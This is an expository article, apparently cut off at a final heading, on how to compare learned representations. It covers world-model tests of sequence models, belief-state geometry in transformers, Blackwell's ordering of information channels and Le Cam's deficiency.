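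The team sampled 30 continuations per pair and gave a pair a zero if even one token fell below the threshold after the second prefix. A low compression score therefore shows that the model's predictions differ somewhere, but not by how much. Training taught the shortest-route model to give legal detours almost no probability, so its low recall is not necessarily a fault. On noisy routes, earlier turns can be evidence about which streets are slow on that trip, so an ideal predictor of the training data might separate prefixes that the map would merge.

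The failures had practical consequences. When Vafa and colleagues replaced 1% of the shortest-route model's moves with the legal move it ranked lowest, its share of valid routes fell from 99% to 66%. When they replaced 10%, the share fell to 6%. The random-walk model still produced valid routes 51% of the time when they replaced 75% of its moves. In the board game Othello, a model trained on championship games scored 0.00 on compression, compared with 0.98 for one trained on random legal games. Varied training data seems to help a great deal, perhaps because it leads to the same state by many paths.

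### What the follow-ups changed

In *Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model*, Balogh and Jelasity (2026) call the 1% threshold ad hoc and replace it with a search for counterexamples. Their attacker plays chess against a model, makes only legal moves, and wins if the model's top choice is illegal. A model is sound if it never makes an illegal choice, and none of their 24 models was sound. Ordinary play did not reveal most of the errors in one model, which was trained by standard next-token prediction on ten million random games. Attacks on it succeeded 97% of the time when they chose the move most likely to provoke an illegal reply, 67% when they chose random moves, and 17% when they chose the moves to which the model gave the highest probability.

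Soundness is weak evidence for a model, although an illegal choice is firm evidence against it. On the five-position line, a model that always predicts S is sound but holds no information about the walker's position.

In 2025 Vafa and colleagues moved from testing what a model predicts to testing how it learns. They labelled each true state 0 or 1 at random, fine-tuned the model on a few labelled prefixes, and repeated this with many random labellings. If the model generalises by state, it should give the same label to prefixes in the same state and often give different labels to prefixes in different states. The researchers scored both tendencies from 0 (uninformative) to 1 (perfect). On the five-position line, where every model's top prediction was always legal, a transformer scored 0.48 for agreement within states and 0.68 for difference between them. An LSTM, an older kind of network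 that carries a single state forward from token to token, scored 0.78 and 0.92.

They also asked which prefixes the models wrongly grouped. On both the line and Othello, the models gave more similar labels to states with the same legal next moves than to states with different ones. On the line, this means they tended to merge positions 2, 3 and 4, which is the partition for a horizon of one. When the team fine-tuned models to output the full Othello board, the models often predicted a wrong board that still had the right set of legal moves.

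### Belief states

In these games the prefix determines the state exactly, but usually a reader can only assign probabilities to the possible states. A hidden Markov model is a source that moves at random between hidden states and emits a symbol at each move. *Transformers Represent Belief State Geometry in their Residual Stream* (Shai, Marzen and colleagues, 2024) calls the probabilities of the source's hidden states, given the symbols so far, a belief state.

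Write the belief state as a row of numbers η. For each symbol x, let T⁽ˣ⁾ be the table whose entry in row i and column j is the probability that a source in state i emits x and moves to state j. After seeing x, the new belief state is

η′ = ηT⁽ˣ⁾ / (ηT⁽ˣ⁾**1**),

where **1** is a column of ones, so the division makes the probabilities add up to 1. The probability that the next symbols are w₁, w₂, …, wₖ is

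P(w₁…wₖ | past) = ηT⁽ʷ¹⁾T⁽ʷ²⁾⋯T⁽ʷᵏ⁾**1**.

This formula depends on the past only through η, so two pasts with the same belief state give every future the same probability. The belief state is therefore a sufficient statistic of the past, but it need not be minimal. If two hidden states behave identically, shifting probability from one to the other changes η without changing any forecast.

One of the paper's examples is a source that endlessly repeats a 0, a 1 and a random bit. A reader who starts at an unknown point and sees 01 knows that the random bit is next. After 10, the next symbol is equally likely to be the fixed 0 or the fixed 1. The next symbol is therefore 0 with probability 1/2 in both cases, but the reader's belief states differ, and so do the probabilities of longer continuations. For example, 00 follows 01 half the time but never follows 10.

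Shai and colleagues trained small transformers on such sources and fitted a linear map from the transformers' activations to the belief states. The first source had three hidden states, and its possible belief states form a fractal inside a triangle. The linear map recovered this fractal from the final layer's activations. When the researchers shuffled the belief states among the inputs, the fitted points collapsed to the centre of the triangle, so the linear fit alone did not produce the fractal.

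Their second source emits two random bits and then the XOR of the two, and many of its 36 belief states give the same prediction for the next symbol. Distances between the fitted points closely matched distances between belief states (R² = 0.95, where 1 is a perfect fit) and matched distances between next-symbol predictions much less closely (R² = 0.31). The transformer had kept distinctions that it did not need for predicting the next symbol. No single layer held the belief state in linear form, so the team had to join the states of all layers to find it.

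The argument about carrying a state forward applies to recurrent networks such as LSTMs. The theory does not strictly require a transformer to store a distinction at the current position, because a transformer can look back at every earlier token and recompute the distinction later. Shai and colleagues therefore present storage across the layers as a hypothesis motivated by the theory. They also cite a hand-built transformer that solves the XOR task without representing belief states linearly, so the linear representation found after training is not necessary for the task.

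### From toy sources to language models

*Constrained belief updates explain geometric structures in transformer representations*, a 2025 follow-up, proposes an attention-based algorithm for how a transformer computes beliefs, which the 2024 experiments did not show. In *Transformers learn factored representations*, Shai, Amdahl-Culleton and colleagues (2026) studied sources made of several independent parts. With five parts, a joint belief state varies in 242 dimensions, while separate beliefs about each part need only 10. The trained transformers used about 10. Early in training, they represented the parts separately even when the parts were not independent and doing so discarded predictive information, so training passes through partitions that are too coarse. *Beliefs in feedback* (2026) extends the result to two processes that influence each other, with R² of at least 0.992 for both.

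All these models had trained on the sources they were tested on. Balcells, Lee and colleagues instead prompted six ordinary open-weight language models with 20,000 letters from each of 40 hidden Markov models, most of them newly designed (*Large Language Models Develop Belief State Geometry In-Context*, 2026). Linear probes recovered the belief states with a peak R² between 0.83 and 0.99. In two of the four families of sources, the hidden states predicted beliefs better than the true next-letter probabilities could, so the models there cannot have represented only those probabilities.

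The team then overwrote the belief component of the hidden states at the last ten positions. The models' predictions moved towards those implied by the inserted belief, while inserting a random belief had no such effect. This is the best evidence so far that language models use these representations. But a belief state determines the next-letter probabilities, and the authors leave open whether the rest of the inserted belief affects predictions beyond the next letter.

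Natural text is harder because nobody knows its hidden states. *Finding Belief Geometries with Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports 13 candidate structures in the language model Gemma-2-9B and treats them as preliminary evidence. *Planting a Latent Variable in Natural-Looking Text* (2026) uses a hidden eight-state Markov chain to steer a language model as it writes ordinary prose, so the text looks natural but its true hidden state is known.

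### Why outputs and hidden states can disagree

The compression and distinction tests and the chess attacks use a model's outputs, as does the labelling test once the model has been fine-tuned. Probes for an intersection, a board or a belief state use hidden states. The taxi model trained on shortest routes did well on the probe (0.91) and badly on compression (0.10). These results are compatible because a successful probe shows that the model separates prefixes that end at different intersections, while compression tests whether it treats prefixes that end at the same intersection as equivalent. Even when the probe succeeds, two prefixes that end at the same intersection may not lead to interchangeable states, because those states may also contain the route, and later layers may let the route affect the predictions.

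A transformer almost surely never merges two texts exactly, so a test of merging there has to measure how similar their representations are. *Finite State Automata Inside Transformers with Chain-of-Thought* (2025) compares which neurons are active on two prompts. If the prompts lead to the same state, its compression score is the number of neurons active on both divided by the number active on at least one. If they lead to different states, its distinction score is one minus that ratio.

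A model may also contain the right information but make little use of it. Balogh and Jelasity found that in most of their chess models, the board positions their probes extracted had no causal role in predicting the next token. In the model trained on ten million random games, moves chosen to confuse the board probe led to illegal replies 54% of the time, less often than random moves did. Balcells and colleagues found a milder gap in the six models, where small predictors trained on the intermediate states usually did better than the models' own outputs. The outputs of one model, Qwen3.5-9B, were typically about as accurate as a rule that uses only the last three to five letters.

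A model can also predict perfectly even though a linear probe for its belief state would fail, as with the hand-built XOR transformer. A probe on any one layer of the trained XOR model would also fail, because the information is spread over several layers.

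## When is one representation better than another for every purpose?

Checking a representation for sufficiency requires a target and usually a loss. But people often use one representation for many tasks, including some they didn't foresee. In the early 1950s the statistician David Blackwell showed how to compare sources of information without choosing a task. In his ranking, a source K is at least as good as a source L only if K does at least as well as L in every task that depends on a stated unknown.

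### Channels, tasks and garbling

Let Y be the unknown, with finitely many values, and let K(y, t) be the probability of observing t when Y = y. These probabilities form a matrix, called a channel, with a row for each value of Y and a column for each observation. Each row adds up to 1. If the observation is a representation h(X), then K(y, t) is the probability that h(X) = t given Y = y.

A decision problem, as defined by Bertschinger and Rauh (2013), in *The Blackwell relation defines no lattice*, has three ingredients. There is a prior p(y), which is the probability of each value before anyone observes anything, a finite set of actions, and a utility u(y, a) for taking action a when Y = y. Utility is a loss with its sign reversed. A person who observes t should take the action with the highest expected utility given t, so the value of the channel in this problem is

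V(K) = Σₜ maxₐ Σᵧ p(y) K(y, t) u(y, a).

A garbling is another matrix G, where G(t, s) is the probability of reporting s after observing t, whatever the value of Y. Its rows also add up to 1. Someone who sees only the reports has a channel L with entries

L(y, s) = Σₜ K(y, t) G(t, s), or in matrix form L = KG.

QuantEcon's online lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* gives an example in which Y has two values and K has three possible observations, with rows (0.6, 0.3, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.3, 0.6). The garbling leaves the two outer observations unchanged and replaces the middle one with either of them with equal probability. The result is a channel L with rows (0.75, 0.25) and (0.25, 0.75).

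### Blackwell's theorem

Blackwell's theorem states that V(K) ≥ V(L) in every decision problem exactly when L is a garbling of K. K is then said to dominate L, or to be above L in the Blackwell order. Bertschinger and Rauh credit Sherman and Stein with the version for finitely many values and observations.

One direction is easy to prove. If L = KG, a person who observes t from K can use the best rule for L by drawing a report s with probability G(t, s) and taking the action the rule assigns to s. For every value of Y, s has the same distribution as an observation from L, so the person gets the same expected utility as someone who observes L. The best rule for K therefore does at least as well as the best rule for L.

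For the other direction, suppose that L is not a garbling of K. Treat each matrix as a point in space, with its entries as coordinates. The matrices KG, for all possible garblings G, form a closed convex set, and L lies outside it. A flat surface, called a separating hyperplane, can then be drawn between L and the set. In coordinates, this means that there are numbers u(y, s) such that

Σ L(y, s) u(y, s) > Σ (KG)(y, s) u(y, s) for every garbling G,

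where both sums run over all y and s. Now read u(y, s) as the utility of an action called s, and let all values of Y be equally likely. Someone who observes L and takes the action with the same name as the observation gets the left-hand sum, divided by the number of values of Y. Any rule for K, even a random one, is a table of the probabilities of each action after each observation, so it is itself a garbling matrix. It therefore earns less, and L beats K in this decision problem.

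*Notes on Blackwell Dominance* (Börgers, 2023) proves this direction with a two-player game. One player chooses a table of losses to make K do worse than L, and the other chooses a garbling of K to prevent this. If the second player has a good enough reply to every table, an equilibrium of the game gives a single garbling that works against all tables, and this garbling reproduces L exactly.

The decisive problem in the proof by separation has one action for each possible observation from L, so problems with more actions are unnecessary. Bertschinger and Rauh show that one prior is also enough if it gives every value of Y a positive probability. This is because multiplying the utilities for each value by a suitable factor has the same effect as changing its prior probability.

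In practice, one can look for the garbling directly by solving

- G(t, s) ≥ 0 for all t and s,
- Σₛ G(t, s) = 1 for each t,
- Σₜ K(y, t) G(t, s) = L(y, s) for all y and s.

All these conditions are linear in the unknown entries of G, so standard linear-programming software can determine whether a solution exists. In the QuantEcon example, a numerical search recovers a garbling from K to L with almost no error but finds none from L to K. If both values of Y are equally likely beforehand, the first observation from K raises the probability of one of them to 6/7, while no observation from L raises it above 3/4. Garbling L only averages the probabilities its observations give, so no garbling of L can produce K.

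The linear program gives only a yes or no answer to whether K can imitate L exactly. When the probabilities are estimated from data, a tiny error can turn a yes into a no. Deficiency instead measures how far K falls short of imitating L.

### From partitions to channels

When the unknown is the input itself and both representations are deterministic, the Blackwell order agrees exactly with the order from finer to coarser partitions of the inputs. If h₂ can be computed from h₁, the computation is a garbling, so h₁ dominates h₂. Conversely, if some garbling turns the channel of h₁ into that of h₂, it must turn h₁(x) into h₂(x) with probability 1 for every input x. Two inputs with the same h₁ state must then have the same h₂ state, so h₁ partitions the inputs at least as finely as h₂.

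When the unknown is a label, one representation can dominate another without being finer. In the three-bit example, the label y agreed with the bit a nine times in ten. Suppose the input also contains a bit d that agrees with y seven times in ten, and that a and d err independently. Neither bit determines the other, so their partitions are incomparable. Yet a dominates d as a source of information about y, because flipping a at random with probability 0.25 produces a bit that agrees with y with probability 0.9 × 0.75 + 0.1 × 0.25 = 0.7, just as d does.

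The flipped copy of a has the same statistical relation to y as d, but it will often differ from d in a particular case, so d can still be useful to someone who already has a. If a is 1, the probability that y is 1 is 0.9, but learning that d is 0 lowers it to about 0.79. Börgers distinguishes two properties. K is more informative than L if having K instead of L is never worse, and K makes L redundant if seeing L as well as K would never help. The Blackwell order covers only the first property, because it depends on how each representation relates to the unknown and not on how the representations relate to each other.

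A representation h is sufficient for Y exactly when the state h(X) is equivalent to the raw input X in the Blackwell order, meaning that each is a garbling of the other. The state is always a garbling of X, because it is computed from X. If h is sufficient for Y, then X is also a garbling of h(X), by the rebuilding argument of Halmos and Savage. Conversely, if each is a garbling of the other, they allow the same lowest log loss, which is possible only if h is sufficient. QuantEcon applies the word to any two channels, calling K "sufficient for" L when L is a garbling of K.

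The order cannot rank the layers of a transformer language model, because each layer is almost surely sufficient for every unknown. It can still separate noisy measurements of a state, outputs with few possible values, and representations that map different inputs to the same value.

### Erasing a bit or flipping it

Suppose Y is a fair bit. Channel A shows Y 70% of the time and a blank otherwise. Channel B always shows a bit, but that bit is wrong 10% of the time. A carries 0.70 bits of information about Y, and B carries 1 − 0.47 = 0.53 bits.

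Even so, B is better for guessing. With A, a person who sees a blank has to guess at random, so the error rate is half of 30%, or 15%, compared with 10% for B. The table compares the channels on this and three other tasks. In the last task, a person may decline a bet or accept it, winning 0.1 if the bit is 1 and losing 0.9 if it is 0.

| Task | A (erases 30%) | B (flips 10%) | Highest erasure rate at which A is at least as good |
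|---|---|---|---|
| Guess the bit (error rate) | 15% | 10% | 20% |
| Report a probability (Brier loss) | 0.075 | 0.090 | 36% |
| Report a probability (log loss in bits) | 0.30 | 0.47 | 46.9% |
| Accept or decline the bet (average gain) | 0.035 | 0 | 100% |

A is better for this bet because it sometimes makes a person certain that the bit is 1. After seeing a 1 from B, the person is only 90% sure, which is just enough to break even on average.

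A dominates B if and only if A erases the bit at most 20% of the time. At exactly 20%, replacing each blank with a coin toss gives the wrong bit 10% of the time, which reproduces B. At a lower rate, one can reproduce B by also flipping some of the bits that come through. At a higher rate, guessing from A is wrong more often than guessing from B. B cannot dominate A unless A always shows a blank, because otherwise A sometimes reveals the bit with certainty, and no garbling of B can do that.

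Mutual information corresponds to a single row of this table. It is the amount by which a channel lowers the best possible log loss, so a channel that dominates another carries at least as much information for every prior. But a channel may carry more information than another for every prior and still not dominate it. *Coarse-graining and the Blackwell Order* (Rauh, Banerjee and colleagues, 2017) cites this result, which János Körner and Katalin Marton showed in 1975. A and B are such a pair, since A carries more information about the bit whatever the prior probability of a 1.

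When the unknown has only two values, bets are enough to determine whether one channel dominates another. For each number t between 0 and 1, consider an optional bet that wins 1 − t if the bit is 1 and loses t if it is 0. The best expected utility in any decision problem is a convex function of the probability that the bit is 1. QuantEcon explains that one can build every such function from the values of these bets, plus a linear part that is the same for both channels. K therefore dominates L exactly when it does at least as well on every bet. Neither A nor B dominates the other, because the bet at t = 0.5 is worth 0.175 with A and 0.2 with B, but the bet at t = 0.9 is worth 0.035 with A and nothing with B.

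### Where the order runs out

Two partitions can also be incomparable, but they always have a coarsest common refinement and a finest common coarsening. The Blackwell order has counterparts to these when the unknown has two values. Any two channels then have a least upper bound, which is the least informative channel that dominates both, and a greatest lower bound, which is the most informative channel that both dominate. *Is This Predictor More Informative than Another?* (2025) applies this two-valued case to calibrated predictors, whose stated probabilities match how often the outcome occurs. It also notes that the order doesn't measure how much more informative one predictor is than another.

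Bertschinger and Rauh show that neither bound has to exist when there are three or more values. Their example has three values arranged in a circle. One channel outputs the true value with probability 1/3 and the next value round the circle with probability 2/3, while the other swaps these probabilities.

The proof uses problems with two actions, where a strategy can be described by three numbers, the probabilities of choosing the first action under each of the three values of Y. The strategies available to someone who observes a given channel form a solid called a zonotope, whose faces are all symmetric about their centres. Every strategy available from both channels is itself a garbling of both, with one report for each action. A greatest lower bound would have to allow all these shared strategies and no others, so its zonotope would be the overlap of the two channels' zonotopes. But in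 this example the overlap has triangular faces, which are not symmetric about their centres. The two channels therefore have no greatest lower bound, and a similar argument rules out least upper bounds.

Another example from the same paper shows that comparing channels on two-action problems can be misleading. Again Y has three equally likely values. Channel K shows the true value half of the time and a blank otherwise, while L always names one of the two false values, chosen at random. K does at least as well as L in every problem with two actions. Now let the task be to name a false value, with a gain of 1 for success and a loss of 5 for naming the true one. L makes this trivial and earns 1 every time. With K, a blank leaves a one-in-three chance of losing 5, so the expected utility after a blank is −1 and the overall average is 0. (Bertschinger and Rauh print −2, but the utilities that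 they specify give 0.)

### Does coarse-graining help?

Rauh and colleagues found a counterexample to a natural idea about what it means to "know more". It uses two independent fair bits, X₁ and X₂, which are related to an unknown S as follows.

| X₁ | X₂ | S | Probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/4 |
| 1 | 0 | 0 or 1, equally likely | 1/4 |
| 1 | 1 | 2 | 1/4 |

Let f(S) be 1 when S = 2 and 0 otherwise, so f merges the values 0 and 1. The bits X₁ and X₂ are equally informative about f(S), because they have the same probabilities given f(S). Once f(S) is known, X₁ gives no further information about S, while X₂ does. X₂ would therefore seem at least as useful as X₁ for any task that depends on S. X₂ also carries about 0.66 bits of information about S, compared with 0.31 for X₁.

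Yet X₁ is better for one such task. Action 0 succeeds if S = 1, action 1 succeeds if S = 2, and neither succeeds if S = 0. Success has utility 1 and failure has utility 0. The best choice is action 0 when X₁ = 0 and action 1 when X₁ = 1. Both succeed half of the time, so the expected utility is 1/2. With X₂ it is only 3/8. When X₂ = 1, either action succeeds half of the time, but when X₂ = 0, action 0 succeeds only a quarter of the time and action 1 never does. X₂ is good at detecting S = 0, but that doesn't help with this task because neither action succeeds in that case.

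The apparent paradox comes from comparing different classes of tasks. The two bits are equally useful for tasks whose utilities depend only on f(S), but they can differ in usefulness on a larger class. The task above is outside the smaller class because its utilities differ between S = 0 and S = 1, which f maps to the same value.

Rauh and colleagues also present the example as a case in which coarse-graining improves a channel. They replace S by f(S) in the channel from S to X₂ and draw a new observation using the probabilities of X₂ given f(S). The new channel has the same probabilities as the one from S to X₁, so someone using it earns 1/2, compared with 3/8 using the original. But this procedure amounts to using a different measuring instrument, whereas a garbling processes an observation already made.

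Changing the input before it enters a channel can easily help. Rauh and colleagues give the example of a channel that always transmits one state correctly but gets the other wrong 10% of the time. Suppose the two states are equally likely, and that recognising the noisy one is worth 2 and recognising the other is worth 1. The average value is then 1.4. Swapping the states before they enter the channel raises it to 1.45, because the more valuable state is now transmitted without error.

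The counterexample is still relevant when researchers compare representations by how well they predict a label. Anyone who knew f(S) could always choose the best action, so f(S) works as a label for the right answer. Two representations can be equivalent for predicting that label and still differ in practice, because mistakes do more harm on some inputs than on others with the same label.

### Weaker orders

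The Blackwell order leaves many pairs incomparable because it covers every possible task. One remedy is to restrict the tasks. *Experiments in the Linear Convex Order* (Chen, 2025) defines a weaker order in which K is above L exactly when K does at least as well in every two-action problem. This order agrees with Blackwell's when the unknown has two values. When there are more, it is easier to check, because one compares weighted sums of probabilities, each a single number, instead of whole lists of probabilities.

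This order also covers a task with more than two actions if the actions can be arranged in a line so that, whatever the person believes, expected utility never rises again along the line once it has started to fall. Estimating a number under squared loss has this property, since guesses get steadily worse as they move away from the mean. Naming a false value lacks it, because whichever action is in the middle, a person who thinks that its value is probably the true one will prefer both of its neighbours. This is why K could be above L for all two-action problems and still do worse than L at naming a false value.

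Blackwell's order has two equivalent descriptions, one in terms of the value of information for decisions and one in terms of how to get from one channel to another. Restricting the tasks can leave an order with no description of the second kind. In *Stochastic Optimization and Coupling*, Yang and Yang (2026) prove that a class of problems has such a description exactly when it is closed under choosing the better problem. This means that if two problems are in the class, so is the problem in which a person first sees the observation and then picks which of the two to face.

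For people who update their beliefs by Bayes' rule, this condition rules out every order weaker than Blackwell's. Yang and Yang show that any class of decision problems that fits Bayes' rule must include all problems with only one action, where expected utility is the average of some fixed payoffs. Choosing the better of two one-action problems is a two-action problem, and adding more options in this way builds every decision problem. The closed class therefore contains them all, and Blackwell's order is the weakest that has both descriptions. Chen's order does not meet the condition, and neither does the one Erich Lehmann introduced in 1988 for unknowns whose values have a natural order. Stronger orders can meet it, such as those that allow only certain kinds of added information, like signals that protect privacy, provided that receiving two of them in succession also counts as an allowed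 kind.

Other work keeps an algebraic test but no longer requires a garbling that someone could carry out. *Prior-Free Blackwell* (2025) considers decision makers who have a set of possible priors instead of one. In the notation used here, its order places K above L exactly when L = KG for some matrix G, which may contain negative numbers. This requirement is so weak that a channel that flips a bit 40% of the time is equivalent to one that flips it 10% of the time, because both matrices have inverses. *Elicitability* (2025) compares channels as tools for eliciting information. Its order only requires K to dominate a version of L that has been through a special "uniform" garbling, so K may be unable to reproduce L itself.

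*Beyond Blackwell* (2026) keeps all the decision problems but restricts the rules a person may use to turn an observation into an action. The easy half of Blackwell's theorem can then fail, because someone who observes K must imitate L by garbling the observation and then applying a rule made for L, and this combined procedure may not be allowed. Processing can therefore make a representation more useful. In ResNet-50, for example, linear probes did better on later layers, although these were computed from earlier ones.

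## How far does one representation fall short of another?

Blackwell's order does not distinguish a narrow failure of dominance from a large one. A channel that erases a fair bit 20% of the time dominates one that flips it 10% of the time. If the erasure rate rises to 20.2%, dominance fails, although a person guessing the bit makes only one more mistake per thousand guesses. Wang (2026), in *Complementary Information Sources*, points out that exact dominance is demanding by design, because a single decision problem in which the other channel does better is enough to rule it out.

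Learned systems often narrowly fail to meet a formal criterion. If a network merges an input for which Y = 1 has probability 0.7500 with one for which it has probability 0.7501, the state is not sufficient for Y, though the merger would hurt performance on hardly any task. Training on a finite sample cannot rule out mergers this slight.

### Le Cam's deficiency

In 1964 the statistician Lucien Le Cam replaced the yes-or-no question with a number called the deficiency. *Le Cam theory on the comparison of statistical models* (Mariucci, 2016) presents it as Le Cam's way of deciding when one experiment is more informative than another.

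It relies on total variation distance, which is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. When there are finitely many outcomes, this equals half the sum of the absolute differences between their probabilities, so it runs from 0 to 1. The deficiency of a channel K relative to a channel L is

δ(K, L) = min over G of max over y of ½ Σₛ |(KG)(y, s) − L(y, s)|.

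Here G is a garbling applied to K to approximate L. For each G, take the approximation error at the value of Y where it is largest. The deficiency is the smallest such error over all garblings, and it is zero exactly when K dominates L.

As before, channel A erases a fair bit Y 30% of the time, and channel B flips it 10% of the time. Replacing each blank from A with a coin toss gives a bit that is wrong 15% of the time. For either value of Y, the distance from B is ½(|0.85 − 0.90| + |0.15 − 0.10|) = 0.05, so the deficiency is at most 0.05. It can't be lower, because someone who could use A to imitate B with an error of d could guess Y with an error rate of at most 10% + d, and the best possible error rate with A is 15%.

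In the other direction, the deficiency is 0.07. The best imitation of A passes on B's bit 70% of the time and gives a blank otherwise. It gives blanks as often as A does, but it gives the wrong value 7% of the time, which A never does.

The larger of the two deficiencies measures how far apart two channels are. *Some thoughts on Le Cam's statistical decision theory* explains that two experiments are close if each is well approximated by a randomization of the other, and that statisticians mostly use the idea to study sequences of experiments that approach a simpler one. The deficiency across a chain of channels is at most the sum of the deficiencies at each step. For example, if K imitates L and L imitates M, each with an error of 0.05, then K can imitate M with an error of at most 0.10.

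Linear programming can find the deficiency for small channels. *On Experiments* (Van Rooyen, 2025) gives a linear program that takes the equations for an exact garbling, allows an error in each one, and minimises the total error, weighted by a prior over Y.

### A factor of two

Some authors, including Van Rooyen and Williamson (2014) in *Le Cam meets LeCun*, leave out the ½, so their distances run from 0 to 2 and the deficiency of A relative to B becomes 0.10. Van Rooyen and Williamson also measure a loss by its largest absolute value, so a loss of size 1 can range from −1 to 1. These two choices cancel, so their theorems need no extra constant.

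Mixing the conventions causes errors. Van Rooyen defines the distance with the ½ but keeps the constants for the full sum. Suppose a right guess has a loss of −1 and a wrong guess a loss of +1. The expected loss is then −0.7 with A and −0.8 with B, a gap of 0.10, but his theorem as printed would limit the gap to 0.05. If the distance includes the ½ and utilities lie between 0 and 1, as in Wang's paper, the constant is again one.

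### The randomization theorem

Le Cam's randomization theorem links the error of imitation to performance. In the form that Wang proves, δ(K, L) equals the largest amount by which the best expected utility with L can exceed the best with K, across all priors and all decision problems with utilities between 0 and 1. If the deficiency is 0.05, replacing B with A therefore lowers the best expected utility by at most 0.05, and by exactly 0.05 when the task is to guess the bit.

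The guarantee follows from the same imitation argument as the easy half of Blackwell's theorem. If a person with K imitates L and applies the best rule for L, then for every value of Y, the distribution of their actions is within δ(K, L) of the distribution they would get with L itself. Changing a distribution by d in total variation distance changes the average of a quantity between 0 and 1 by at most d, so the person does at most δ(K, L) worse on average than someone with L.

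A two-player game can show that some task has a loss this large. One player chooses a garbling of K, and an opponent chooses a prior and a table of utilities, with one action for each possible observation from L. Observations are used as actions, and the opponent wins the expected utility under L minus the expected utility under the garbled K. Against a fixed garbling, the opponent should put all the prior on the value of Y where the garbled K differs most from L, and reward the observations that the garbled K produces less often than L does. The opponent then wins the total variation distance at that value, so the smallest loss the first player can guarantee is δ(K, L).

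By the minimax theorem, the opponent could win just as much by choosing first. So there is a single task on which even the best garbling of K falls short by δ(K, L), or a sequence of tasks on which the shortfall gets arbitrarily close to δ(K, L). Any rule for K is a garbling, so this shortfall is a real gap in performance. When the deficiency is zero, the argument reduces to Blackwell's theorem.

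For the reverse comparison, such a task gives 1 point for naming the bit correctly, 0 for naming it wrongly and 0.9 for declining to answer. Someone using A answers when the bit is visible and declines after a blank, which scores 0.7 + 0.3 × 0.9 = 0.97 on average. With B, answering and declining both score 0.9 on average. The difference of 0.07 is the deficiency.

The theorem requires utilities to be on a bounded scale, because multiplying them all by a thousand would multiply the gap by a thousand. It does not cover log loss, which has no upper limit. For example, a channel that flips a fair bit 1% of the time has a deficiency of 0.01 relative to seeing the bit itself, but the lowest log loss achievable from the channel's output is about 0.08 bits higher than from the bit.

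Wang extends the theorem to a person who has several sources and picks one after learning the task. A choice between two representations can then replace a third, even if each alone falls well short of it. For example, suppose Y has three values. One source reveals whether Y is the first value, and another reveals whether it is the third. A third source reveals one of these two facts, chosen by a coin toss, and identifies which fact it is. Each of the first two sources has a deficiency of 0.25 relative to the third. But someone who can choose between them for each task never does worse than with the third source, because its expected payoff is the average of theirs, and the better of the two is at least that average.

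### Features that serve every task

Deficiency compares channels for one stated unknown, but people often train a representation on unlabelled data before they know what they will use it for. Van Rooyen and Williamson asked when such a representation is good enough for any later task. They fixed only the distribution of the inputs X and allowed any unknown related to X, any prior consistent with that distribution, and any bounded loss. They called a representation "generic features of quality ε" if using it instead of the raw input never raises the lowest expected loss by more than ε times the size of the loss.

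Their main result is that the hardest task is to rebuild the input. For losses between 0 and 1, a representation costs at most r in every task exactly when some decoder can recover the input from the state with an average error probability of at most r. (In their units, the error is at most ε/2.)

A representation adds at most r to the expected loss in every task exactly when a decoder can recover the input from it with an error probability of at most r. If such a decoder exists, a person can apply the best rule for raw inputs to the decoded input. This can increase the loss only when the decoder makes an error, and each error adds at most 1, so the expected loss rises by at most r. Conversely, recovering the input is itself one of the tasks, and someone with the raw input never fails at it. A representation that adds at most r to the expected loss in every task must therefore allow recovery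 with an error probability of at most r.

For a deterministic representation, the best decoder outputs the most probable input in each block. In the example with three fair bits, h2 = (a, b XOR c) has two equally likely inputs per block, so its reconstruction error is 1/2. The later state h3 = a has four per block and an error of 3/4. The error is at most half the conditional entropy H(X | h(X)), measured in bits. This limit is 1/2 for h2, which equals its actual error, and 1 for h3. Van Rooyen and Williamson use this inequality to justify the older "infomax" principle of choosing the features that leave the least uncertainty about the input.

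The total error over stacked layers is at most the sum of the layers' errors, each measured on the states that the layer actually receives. This is because, if each layer has a decoder to recover the previous state, running the decoders from the last layer to the first recovers the input unless at least one of them fails. In the three-bit example, the steps from h1 to h2 and from h2 to h3 each have an error of 1/2, so the bound is 1, while the true error is 3/4.

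This gives some support to methods that train a network one layer at a time, as in the deep belief networks of the 2000s. It also explains the appeal of autoencoders, which learn to reproduce their input from an intermediate state. But the theorem sets a standard that few useful representations should meet. The state h3 loses nothing when the task is to guess the fact y, which nine times in ten agrees with a, yet it fails badly as a generic feature. Discarding one fair coin toss independent of the rest of the input raises the reconstruction error to at least 1/2, because guessing that toss counts as a task. Reconstruction must also be exact, so a decoded picture with one wrong pixel is scored the same as a blank one.

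Van Rooyen and Williamson raise these doubts themselves. In one of their examples, the sample mean of normally distributed data is sufficient for the unknown mean of the distribution, but no comparable compression of the data works for every task. They suggest restricting the losses or the kinds of unknown, and describe the theory of such restrictions as uncharted.

This standard is too easy for transformer language models to meet. They almost surely never give two different prompts the same representation, so every layer counts as a perfect set of generic features.

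### Deficiency as a training objective

Banerjee and Montúfar (2018), in *The Variational Deficiency Bottleneck*, used a relative of deficiency to train networks. They started from the information bottleneck, a method that looks for a representation Z that keeps little information about the input X but much about the target Y. An encoder e turns X into a random Z, and a decoder d turns Z into probabilities for Y. Their objective is

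min over e′ of D(κ ‖ d∘e′) + β I(Z; X),

where κ gives the true probabilities of Y for each input, d∘e′ gives those of a model with encoder e′, and D is the average Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is the extra log loss from using the model's probabilities instead of the true ones. The number β sets the price of keeping information about the input.

Besides using a different measure of distance, the first term varies what goes into the decoder, whereas Le Cam's deficiency garbles the output of a channel. The term therefore measures how well a decoder could do with the best encoder, rather than what a given representation retains. In one of the paper's examples, X equals a fair bit Y, except that it is blank one time in six, and Z is a copy of X with a further fifth of the visible bits blanked. Z is plainly worse, and its Le Cam deficiency relative to X is 1/12. But the new measure is zero,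 because both channels lead to the same conclusions from the same symbols (certainty after a 0 or a 1, even odds after a blank).

In practice they trained the encoder and decoder on the loss

−log[(1/M) Σⱼ d(y | zⱼ)] + β D(e(Z | x) ‖ r(Z)),

where z₁ to z_M are random states drawn for the same input and r is a standard normal distribution. The older variational information bottleneck averages the logarithms instead of taking the logarithm of the average. The two losses agree when M = 1.

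On MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, going from one sample to twelve removed about 50 bits of information about the input at one setting of β, and none about the digit. Accuracy barely changed, from 98.69% to 98.78%. On digits with added noise, blur and other corruptions, the new variants made 6% to 15% fewer errors than the older method. On corrupted photographs from CIFAR-10, they made between 3% fewer errors and slightly more. The method is a modest regulariser, but these results don't show that a network's states have low deficiency in Le Cam's sense.

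### Transfer from good sensors to bad ones

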